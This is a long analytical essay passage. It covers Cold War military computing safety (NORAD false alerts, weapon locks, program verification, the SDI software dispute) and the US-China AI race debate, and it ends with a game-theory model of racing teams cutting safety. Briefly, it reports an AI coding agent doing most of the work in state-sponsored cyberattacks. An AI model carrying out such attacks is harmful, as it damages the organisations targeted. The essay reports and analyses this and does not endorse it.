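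Early on 9 November 1979, test software simulating a Soviet attack got into the live warning displays. William Odom, a military aide, telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and told him that 250 missiles were coming. In a second call he raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. These details come from the memoirs of Robert Gates, then a White House aide, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to records later published by the Archive, a private research institute that collects declassified documents. The Archive also reports that NORAD had at one point concluded that an "attack was underway". Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, but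 the president was not aboard.

The next failures came in June 1980. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. Then a 46-cent circuit malfunctioned and began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, reconstructs the false alert of 3 June 1980. At 2:26 a.m., Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more 18 seconds later. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. But the satellites and radars had detected nothing, different command posts were seeing different numbers, and the pattern didn't make sense as an attack. Within minutes, officers at every post had decided that the data were false. The fault recurred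 three days later while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the crews started their engines again.

Some of the repairs added basic protections that had been missing. NORAD had been unable to see what it was sending to the other posts, so it added a display for this. It also took the missile counts out of its test message. BBN helped design a mathematical check for corrupted messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's report with the sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. NORAD also built a separate centre for testing software, so that a simulated attack could not reach the live system again.

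Officials disagreed about how dangerous the alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war, because trained people had caught the machine's mistake. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) stated that false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Both may be true, since a crisis can begin without a launch. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had written to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, said that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

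Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, warned Carter to expect more false alerts but trusted in "human safeguards". The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident, as the National Security Archive recounts. The same false data might have had worse results during a political crisis, or if the Soviets had been testing real missiles that night. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, thought the safeguards had weakened in the late 1970s, when war plans began to include launching while an attack was still on its way. Sagan and Blair have the better argument, because the officers could easily recognise the errors only when the sensors showed no attack, and nobody could guarantee that every time. Even Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the command posts would have recognised a real attack that followed a burst of false data.

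The system was also badly managed. GAO found that the military had made NORAD use standard command computers that did not suit its job, and had split the contracts among four offices, only one of them at NORAD. GAO testified the same year that the Pentagon had come to routinely plan its computer purchases poorly and force users' needs to fit particular equipment. GAO reported that by 1985 the false events had still not stopped, and that modern equipment would not be ready before 1992.

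Wiener had foreseen part of this problem. People had only minutes to judge what a computer told them, and they coped because they had a second source of information. But the NORAD computers did not learn or make choices. Their faults could be fixed with a better circuit and a better test procedure, which would not have corrected a badly scored war game.

### Weapons that must always work and never go off

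A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never go off otherwise. These requirements conflict. A lock helps prevent the weapon from being used without an order, but it can also keep the weapon from working when it should, because a crew that has lost contact with its headquarters may be unable to get the code.

In December 1960, members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases and saw American bombs on allied aircraft guarded by little more than a sentry. In June 1962, on the advice of Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy ordered electronic locks, called permissive action links, for nuclear weapons in Europe. The locks prevent a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code, and later models shut down after too many wrong attempts. If a lock takes six digits and allows ten tries, a thief who guesses has one chance in 100,000 of opening it.

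Preventing accidental explosions required devices other than code locks. Engineers at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, put a barrier in the path of the firing current that lets the current through only after receiving a particular pattern of signals, which stray electricity is very unlikely to produce. They placed it beside parts designed to fail early in a fire, so that the fire would disable the bomb before the barrier failed. In 1968 the Pentagon required that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion in new weapons be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in any single accident.

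Very few civilian machines had to meet such strict figures. The armed forces did not always welcome the devices. The Navy kept coded locks off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War because it worried about losing contact with the boats. Blair claimed that Strategic Air Command had set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch, but the Air Force denies this. Many older bombs went without the new accident protection for years, even though Sandia's engineers pressed for it.

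The Soviet Union worried more that an order to retaliate would never arrive. In the 1980s it developed Perimeter, a partly automatic system for retaliating after an American strike had killed its leaders. If contact with the leaders was lost and sensors detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles. According to the National Security Archive, Blair was uneasy that the system depended on so few people and so much automation.

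### Proving that a computer keeps secrets

ARPA's support for time-sharing created a security problem, because once many people used one computer, someone without a clearance might share the machine with secret files. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001) how this worry led to defence funding, much of it from the NSA, for program verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program does what its specification requires.

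In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who worked for an Air Force contractor, produced the best-known specification. It has two core rules. A user may not read anything above his clearance. A program with access to secret material may not write to a less secret file, because a hidden instruction in the program could otherwise copy the secrets into a file a spy could read.

Testing cannot establish that a system always obeys these rules. If it offers 20 operations, there are about ten trillion different sequences of ten steps. A proof gets round this in two stages:

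1. Show that the system obeys both rules when it starts.
2. Show that if the system obeys the rules before an operation, it still obeys them afterwards, and do this for each of the 20 operations.

It follows that no sequence of operations, however long, can break the rules. But the proofs ran to thousands of tedious steps, so researchers needed programs to find and check them. McCarthy had argued in the early 1960s that programmers should prove their programs correct instead of debugging them. The security agencies now had a reason to fund automatic theorem proving, which had looked like the least military part of AI when Newell and Simon began it.

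From 1983 the Pentagon's criteria for secure computers reserved the highest rating for systems whose designers had formally verified the design. Few products earned it. Critics had already objected that mathematicians trust a proof because colleagues read and use it, which nobody would do with a machine's proof about a program. A proof also shows only that a program fits its specification. If the specification leaves something out, the program can be provably correct and still do harm, a problem closer to Wiener's concern.

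### How safe is safe enough?

Engineers also had to decide how much risk to accept. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial nuclear reactors, helped found the field that tries to quantify acceptable risk. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025), he recommended that the risk nuclear power poses to any one person not exceed the risks of routine living, about a 10⁻⁴ chance of death a year, or 100 deaths a year among a million people. He recommended that designers aim for a much lower risk of 10⁻⁸.

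As they quote it, the lower figure of 10⁻⁸ is wrongly equated with 0.1 deaths a year per million people. The correct equivalent is 0.01 deaths a year, or one death per million people in a century.

Starr thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with estimating a risk, and the public's representatives decide how much of it to accept. He distinguished risk to each individual from risk to society as a whole, and observed that military organisations and autocracies give too much weight to the second. Khlaaf and West use his work to criticise present military AI, but Starr's thresholds were for power stations. They are evidence that people trained in the weapons programme could set careful limits for a civilian industry, but weaker evidence of how the military treated its own machines.

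His method also depends on failures that can be counted. Engineers can measure how often valves stick and pumps fail, and combine the figures. Nobody had comparable records of learning machines that achieved a victory on points at the cost of the country, so the danger Wiener described could not be given a number and compared with Starr's limits.

### The missile shield that nobody could test

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that could destroy Soviet missiles in flight. The Strategic Defense Initiative that followed would have needed software to find thousands of missiles among decoys, track them and assign weapons to them within minutes. The Pentagon set up a panel to study the computing and paid each member $1,000 a day. One member, the software engineer David Parnas, resigned in June 1985.

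Unlike Weizenbaum, Parnas had no objection to military work, and he had advised the Navy for years on the flight software of an attack aircraft. He explained his resignation in a set of short essays, published that year as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. He began by arguing that a few tests reveal less about a program than about most other things engineers build. If a bridge can carry ten tonnes and twelve tonnes, engineers can infer that it can also carry eleven. But changing one digit in a program can change everything it does, so engineers come to trust large programs mainly by using them and repairing what goes wrong.

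The missile shield's designers could not know in advance exactly what Soviet missiles and decoys would look like, and they could not stage a realistic nuclear attack as a test. In a war, parts of the network would be under fire, and the battle would be over before anyone could fix an error. Parnas did not expect AI to help, because programs built from rules of thumb behave unpredictably in situations their authors have not considered. He did not expect program verification to help either, because there was no reliable specification to prove the program against.

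He also concluded that Americans would keep their missiles if they could not trust the shield, and that the Soviets would build more of their own because they could not be sure it would fail.

The rest of the panel, known as the Eastport Group, replied in December 1985 that the software was feasible if the Pentagon designed the whole defence around the software. The group agreed that a single, tightly controlled system would be a mistake and proposed many battle stations that would work with little coordination, so that engineers could test them separately and losing a few would not matter. Other supporters pointed to the American telephone network, a vast, scattered system that relied on software and worked well every day.

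Separate stations protect against damage much better than against a shared mistake. If each of ten stations has a one in ten chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. But if all ten run the same program, and the failure comes from that program misreading a new kind of decoy, they fail together, and the chance is one in ten. The telephone network is also a weak comparison, because its engineers had decades of ordinary calls in which to find errors, and no enemy was designing calls to defeat it.

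Colleagues had told Parnas privately that the shield would not work, but that the programme would pay for useful research. He thought that taking the money on those terms was close to fraud. Oceanographers had made the same bargain, which they called "painting their projects blue", but the promise now was to protect the country from nuclear attack.

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) took the argument to the public. It had grown out of discussions among computer scientists in Palo Alto in 1981, and had already criticised Strategic Computing, DARPA's plan for military AI. Many of its members came from the research community that ARPA had built. Severo Ornstein, a founder, had worked on ARPA's computer network at BBN, and Terry Winograd had written one of the most admired AI programs of the early 1970s at MIT. In October 1985 CPSR helped organise a debate at MIT in which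 Parnas and Weizenbaum faced two members of the Eastport Group.

Another member, Brian Cantwell Smith, came closest to connecting this dispute with Wiener's. His essay *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) begins with a false alarm in October 1960, when a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon and its computer reported a missile attack. The equipment was working properly, but its designers had not thought about the moon. Smith argued that every program rests on a simplified model of the world, and that a proof of correctness shows only that the program matches that model.

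In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment largely agreed with Parnas, finding a significant chance that such a defence would fail catastrophically in its first battle. The Clinton administration ended the programme in its original form in 1993, so nobody learned whether the software would have worked.

### Crowded out, or protected?

One reading of this record is that the military's needs crowded out concern about machines' goals. The agency with the most money for AI never funded research on what might happen if a capable machine pursued a badly chosen objective. Wiener, who saw the problem most clearly, had also cut himself off from the main source of funds.

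But military funding could have crowded out research on machines' goals only if someone had wanted to do that research. In oceanography, Frederick Aldrich had to wait for the Navy's submarine, but no one has found a similar case in AI of a researcher who proposed to study machines' goals and was refused. Such a proposal might well have passed the Pentagon's tests of military relevance, since Wiener's own example was a machine that fights a nuclear war. In the 1960s, Minsky could have paid for the work without asking anyone. Sponsors without a military purpose were no more interested, and Samuel, who dismissed Wiener's concern, worked for IBM.

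The weakness of the machines explains more, since a robot that needed carefully prepared rooms to push a block around gave people little reason to fear it. Even so, someone could easily have studied Wiener's problem by giving the checkers program a slightly wrong scoring rule and watching what it learned. Nobody did, probably more because of the researchers' interests than the Pentagon's.

Military sponsors produced some safety engineering as rigorous as any in civilian life, including the protections inside nuclear weapons and early work on program proofs. The warning system was less rigorous, and before June 1980 NORAD kept no records of how often its equipment sent false data. Civil aviation had meanwhile adopted its own one-in-a-billion standard, for catastrophic failures per hour of flight, without a Soviet threat to justify it.

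Defence agencies spent most on safety where a failure would have defeated their own purposes, by revealing a secret, setting off a bomb at home or starting a war by mistake. The national-security framing led engineers to protect machines against spies, careless crews, disloyal officers and faulty parts. It gave them no reason to examine the objective, which the sponsor set. CPSR and Parnas did question the objective, but Parnas had to leave the panel to do so.

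## The race argument returns, 1993 to 2026

By 1993, proponents of the race argument had lost both of the rivals they had cited. The Soviet Union had broken up, and Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government plan for intelligent computers, had fallen short of its goals. DARPA had pointed to that project in the 1980s when it asked Congress to support Strategic Computing. American fears of losing an AI race to China emerged only in 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. By then private companies were paying for most AI research.

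### Who pays for AI now

Neural networks, which had little support under ARPA, improve with more data and computing power. Internet companies had plenty of both, and better AI made their products more valuable, so they had reasons to pay for research that had nothing to do with defence.

In 1988 federal spending on AI outside Strategic Computing was $159 million. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, as Transformer reports. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) points out that actual spending has fallen well behind that announcement. A one-year budget request, an investment made over several years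 and an unfulfilled plan are hard to compare, but the Pentagon is clearly no longer the main funder of AI.

DARPA made the race argument to Congress to get money, which it then gave to laboratories on its own terms. Companies now make the argument to officials. Since they can pay for their own research, they often ask instead for things like electricity, military contracts, permission to train on copyrighted work and freedom from state laws. The argument probably now has less influence on which questions researchers study and more on the rules they work under.

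Officials also depend on the companies to explain the technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares this dependence with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest exaggerated foreign threats. In the 1962 scare over Soviet cybernetics, by contrast, the CIA raised the alarm, and the scientists who dismissed it included Herbert Simon, whose own field stood to gain from it.

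### From China's plan to the chip controls

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, describing a contest at least as important as the space race. Also in 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Transformer, citing the *New Yorker*, reports that one official later concluded the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

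Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, used the race argument against regulation in 2018, when he testified to the Senate after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused Facebook users' data. He warned that if the United States restricted work on technologies such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square to court the Chinese government. China did have ambitions in AI. In October 2018, President Xi Jinping told the country to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", as quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

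In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not ready for this competition. It called for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's budget request for AI only slightly more than doubled over the next three years, but the commission's advice on exports had more effect.

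In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, the machines that make them and related technical help. Earlier restrictions had targeted particular Chinese firms. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls the new controls a decisive shift because they targeted the computing power behind all leading AI systems. Chips suited export controls because a leading model needs thousands of them, very few factories can make them, and physical goods are much easier to stop at a border than ideas.

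Government officials, as well as companies seeking contracts or lighter regulation, were behind these controls. Transformer, drawing on reporting by *WIRED*, traces much of the work to a few officials with ties to a Georgetown University think tank. One of them, Jason Matheny, had worked for Schmidt's commission and had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how concern about the misuse of advanced AI narrowed in 2021 and 2022 to concern about China, especially what China might do if it reached AGI first.

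### Decisive strategic advantage

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some Biden officials came to think that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that the country could establish lasting dominance over all rivals. The idea depends on whether a small lead would grow that large once AI begins to improve itself.

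If two laboratories follow the same path six months apart, and AI doubles in ability every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as its rival, which is useful but hardly decisive. The gap widens if AI does more and more of the research, so that each doubling takes half as long as the one before: 12 months, then 6, then 3, and so on. After a little over 23 months, the leader has completed five doublings and is 32 times as capable as when it started. The rival is only a little past month 17 on the same path, so it has not finished its second doubling and is less than four times as capable as when it started, which puts the leader ahead by more than eight to one.

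In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt that progress would speed up like this. Returns on research usually diminish, and shortages of hardware and electricity would limit even an AI that could improve its own programs. If each doubling took longer than the last, the rival would gradually catch up.

A large technical lead would also have to produce military power. Some analysts fear that a superhuman AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues discuss, thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks an AI could attack. But nobody has seen a superhuman AI, so predictions about what it could do to a nuclear arsenal are little more than guesses.

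Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the idea famous with his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants. He also defended racing on safety grounds, arguing that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to make its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes both that China would not go to war to prevent an American victory and that the American government would want to use its lead that way. Aschenbrenner later started an investment fund, now said to manage over $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. He could profit if governments followed his advice, though someone who sincerely believed his predictions might invest the same way.

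That October, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente" in which a coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly and keep the best chips from its rivals. It would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they became liberal democracies. Those that refused would face a coalition with much stronger armed forces.

A month later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an American programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". Altman had said in 2017 that China had such a project.

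### Selling chips to the rival

President Trump's administration still treated AI as a race with China but changed the definition of winning. Its AI adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, who led its AI policy, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". On that view, selling American chips to Chinese companies could help the United States win by keeping those companies dependent on American technology.

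The administration did not follow this view consistently. In April 2025 it stopped exports to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits, but it let them resume three months later, according to Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. It later allowed sales of the H200. Those chips passed through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

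Companies also drew opposite conclusions from the race. Anthropic, whose models compete with Chinese ones, wanted tighter chip controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

### "When the chips are down"

In *When the chips are down*, an April 2026 paper, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim traced this use of the race argument through sources such as newspaper advertisements, company submissions and congressional hearings, and matched it with what each speaker wanted from the government. One of the four also wrote Transformer's article, which presents much of the work.

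They found that technology companies had used the race argument to push for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. OpenAI's advice to the Trump administration on its AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, including one on copyright. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, urged the Pentagon to spend more on it. Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The four also linked changes in policy to changes in who influenced the government. Under Biden these were people worried about AGI, and under Trump they were investors and executives who wanted to sell American technology abroad.

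*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a separate analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, supports part of this. Industry witnesses often connected light regulation with American values and contrasted it with China's approach, and several senators then made the same connection.

This method is good at showing who made the argument and when, but it can't show how much the argument changed policy. Officials had their own reasons to worry about China, including a plan that China itself published, which is where the paper's history begins. An argument can also be true even if a company benefits from it, just as Soviet bombers were real even though the Air Force benefited from fear of them.

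This research also has overlapping funding. Transformer discloses that its main funder, a foundation, also funded two of the think tanks the article credits with shaping Biden's chip controls. In this case, though, the journalists criticised their funder's grantees.

### The case that the race is real

People who think the race is real can argue for it without showing that China has an AGI project. Dodge and Hochberg start from the claim that the two governments' aims are incompatible. They write that China is planning an invasion of Taiwan, and that AI adds to the power of any state that has it. On this view, a large lead in AI would make China better able to pursue its existing aims, whatever its plans for AGI.

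They also point to attacks that Chinese spies have already carried out with AI. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code program to attack about 30 companies and government bodies. The AI did 80 to 90% of the work itself, and about four of the attacks succeeded. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a newer model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of unknown security flaws in all major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to the model. A hostile state that had such a model first could exploit the flaws before anyone fixed them.

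Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude largely wrote the part of their paper that contains these cases, although Anthropic itself announced both incidents. The espionage is good evidence that China's government will use AI against its rivals, but weaker evidence of a Chinese lead, since the spies used an American model.

They conclude that an agreement to limit AI would hurt only the side that complied, because China would cheat and inspectors could not tell a military model from a commercial one. They want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible while denying China chips, software and expertise.

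China's progress makes the race argument more urgent. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reasoned through problems step by step and reportedly cost less than $6 million to train. Within a week, Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value in a single day. Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that China's strength lies in having dozens of capable AI developers, compared with three leading American companies. On this view, if controls ruined one Chinese company, many others could replace it.

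### The case that it is misdescribed

Critics of the race argument begin with China's official plans. AI+, the country's main AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to use AI throughout the economy, partly to make up for an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, does mention "general artificial intelligence", but commits China only to exploring ways of developing it. The usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, and the state planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity.

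Another part of the case is that Zhipu, one of China's best-known AI developers, had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing, less than a sixth of what Microsoft had put into OpenAI. The Chinese government had also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a national AGI project would require. Writing in The Wire China in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke concluded that American companies were racing one another to AGI and using fear of China to justify it.

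Much of this case comes from one researcher, Ó hÉigeartaigh. He co-wrote both the *Wire China* article and the April 2026 paper, and Rendall and colleagues rely on him for their strongest statement that Americans created the race narrative. But anyone can check the Chinese plans, and specialists at the Carnegie Endowment and the Brookings Institution read China's policy much as he does.

A government's published plans are imperfect evidence of its intentions. The United States did not announce the Manhattan Project in 1942. An AGI project today would be harder to hide, because it would need enormous data centres and a lot of electricity, but a government could start one quickly by taking over the computers of its largest companies.

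The claim that China isn't racing to AGI is also truer of its government than of its companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. If one of these companies succeeded, the Chinese state might gain the advantage without having planned for it.

Arbel and Tokson have a different objection, which would hold even if Beijing were trying as hard as it could. They argue that AI has no finish line like the Moon landing, and that the leader's discoveries soon help its pursuers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but other laboratories could see from o1's success that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Anthropic has also accused three Chinese companies of copying more directly, by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more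 than 16 million exchanges with its models. The companies could train their own models on the answers, a method called distillation.

If advances spread like this, an American company that speeds up will also speed up its Chinese rivals. Supporters of the race can answer that the United States should guard its models better. Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads in other technologies have lasted for decades, including those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. They think AI is different because its advances spread through papers, products and people who change jobs. That is convincing for ideas, but the computing power needed to use them is much harder to copy.

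### Models and chips in late 2026

Chinese models are now close behind American ones. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that Chinese models performed 6% below American models in June 2026, compared with 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous 12 months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3% in October. But in late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

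These estimates conflict less than they seem to. If the best American model scores 100 on some index and the best Chinese model scores 97, the gap is 3%. China needs nine months to close it if scores rise by four points a year, but only three months if they rise by twelve. A policymaker can therefore infer little about time from a percentage without knowing the pace of progress. All of the estimates support the claim that Chinese companies are serious competitors, but they don't show whether those companies are trying to overtake or just to keep up cheaply.

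The United States is much further ahead in computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that it has ten times as much as China, and reports no Chinese equivalent of the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are spending on data centres. But official sales are a poor guide to China's computing power. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached the country.

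Some of the firm's evidence comes from trade statistics. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) notes that China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Part of the gap is innocent, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them. A Taiwanese server that goes through Malaysia therefore appears only in China's figures. More suspiciously, shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far too much for ordinary servers. The figures can't show exactly how many of the units held restricted chips, but they are strong evidence of large-scale smuggling.

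Smuggling on this scale shows that Chinese buyers badly want computing power, but not what they want it for, because a company that puts AI into factories and phones needs the same chips as one trying to build AGI.

American policy was confused until November. In July the export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached China, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* later reported that Kessler had also pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. In October Rendall and colleagues could still cite these sales as a sign that the United States itself was not consistently racing.

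That became harder to argue in mid-November, when the Commerce Department began treating remote use of powerful AI chips as an export. Chinese companies now need a licence to rent large numbers of restricted chips in foreign data centres, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of that firm's reporting. The same week, Nvidia announced that it would stop selling the H200 in China. Trump was still preparing for talks with Xi, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026). The United States was acting more like a country in a race than it had a year earlier, but the evidence that China's government was racing to AGI was not much stronger.

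### Which race?

Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Inspectors or spies could find out whether China has a secret AGI project, and customs investigators could improve the estimates of smuggled chips. Evidence could also show whether AI research will speed itself up enough to turn a lead of months into lasting dominance, though it may come only after that has happened. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) thinks such a breakaway is unlikely because Chinese laboratories usually trail by only months, and adds that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted just four years. Neither point would count for much if AI began to improve itself, since four years would then be a very long time.

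Other disagreements are about what "race" means. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two races, one among a few companies and one between two superpowers. Hardly anyone disputes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are racing one another. When Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race a fiction, he means a contest between governments to reach AGI and dominate the world. An official can therefore reject his conclusion by pointing to competition that Ó hÉigeartaigh has never denied.

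The two sides also define winning differently. Aschenbrenner thinks the country that builds AGI first wins. By that definition, China's AI+ plan is evidence against a race, and selling China advanced chips would be reckless. Sacks thinks the winner is the country whose technology the rest of the world uses. AI+ and China's free models then make China a determined competitor, and selling it chips could be a way for the United States to win.

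## Does believing in a race reduce caution?

A laboratory that thinks a rival is close may cut its safety work even if the rival is far behind or does not exist. Whether believing in a race reduces caution is therefore a separate question from whether China is racing. Someone can think China is a determined competitor and still doubt that competition makes American developers careless. Much of the evidence comes from mathematical models of how competitors behave and from surveys of the public.

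### A choice between speed and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model, which researchers still cite, of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

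A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then face the same choice, pick the same safety level, and each win with probability 1/*n*. A team thinking of lowering its safety level by 0.01 has to weigh two effects:

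- Its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ. Winning is worth *s*, and losing to a rival with the same safety level is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is 0.01 × *se*/μ.
- In the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now 0.01 more likely. The expected loss is 0.01/*n*.

Teams keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens at

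*s* = μ/(*ne*), or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

With μ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, and four in five races end in disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, and five teams choose 0.4.

The race argument could change two of these numbers. Describing a rival's victory as a catastrophe raises *e*, and warning of rivals raises a team's estimate of *n*. A team with no rivals gains nothing by cutting corners, so it should choose complete safety. If it wrongly believes it has one equally matched rival, and its enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.5 and so accepts a 50% risk of disaster, even though it has no rival.

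But competition does not always reduce caution in this model. With μ = 2, two teams choose complete safety even at an enmity of 1, because differences in capability matter much more than the small gain in speed from skimping on safety. Whether competition reduces caution therefore depends on how much time precautions take. Armstrong and colleagues leave out the possibility that carelessness slows a team down, for example because an unreliable system fails and has to be rebuilt.

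### Why knowing a rival's position can add risk

In the model, a team that knows it is ahead takes more care, but only as much as its lead allows.

Suppose the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ, and both know it. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up can win only by setting its own at *s* − Δ or lower. Winning would then be worth at most *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between them. The leader therefore sets *s* to Δ/*e*, the highest level at which the runner-up won't compete. At an enmity of 1, a leader with a lead of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.8, while one with a lead of 0.1 chooses 0.1, which results in disaster nine times out of ten.

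Narrow leads are more common than wide ones. With two teams and μ = 1, the average lead is one-third, so at an enmity of 1 the average risk is two-thirds. The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

Teams that know only their own capability take more risk the weaker they are, so the worst disasters come from races in which every team is weak. At the lower level of enmity, it is safer for teams to know every team's capability than only their own. But at both levels, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

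News of a close race is especially dangerous in this model. If developers believed estimates that put Chinese models a few percent behind American ones, and reasoned like the teams in the model, both sides would move towards the lowest safety levels.

### When rivals can respond to each other

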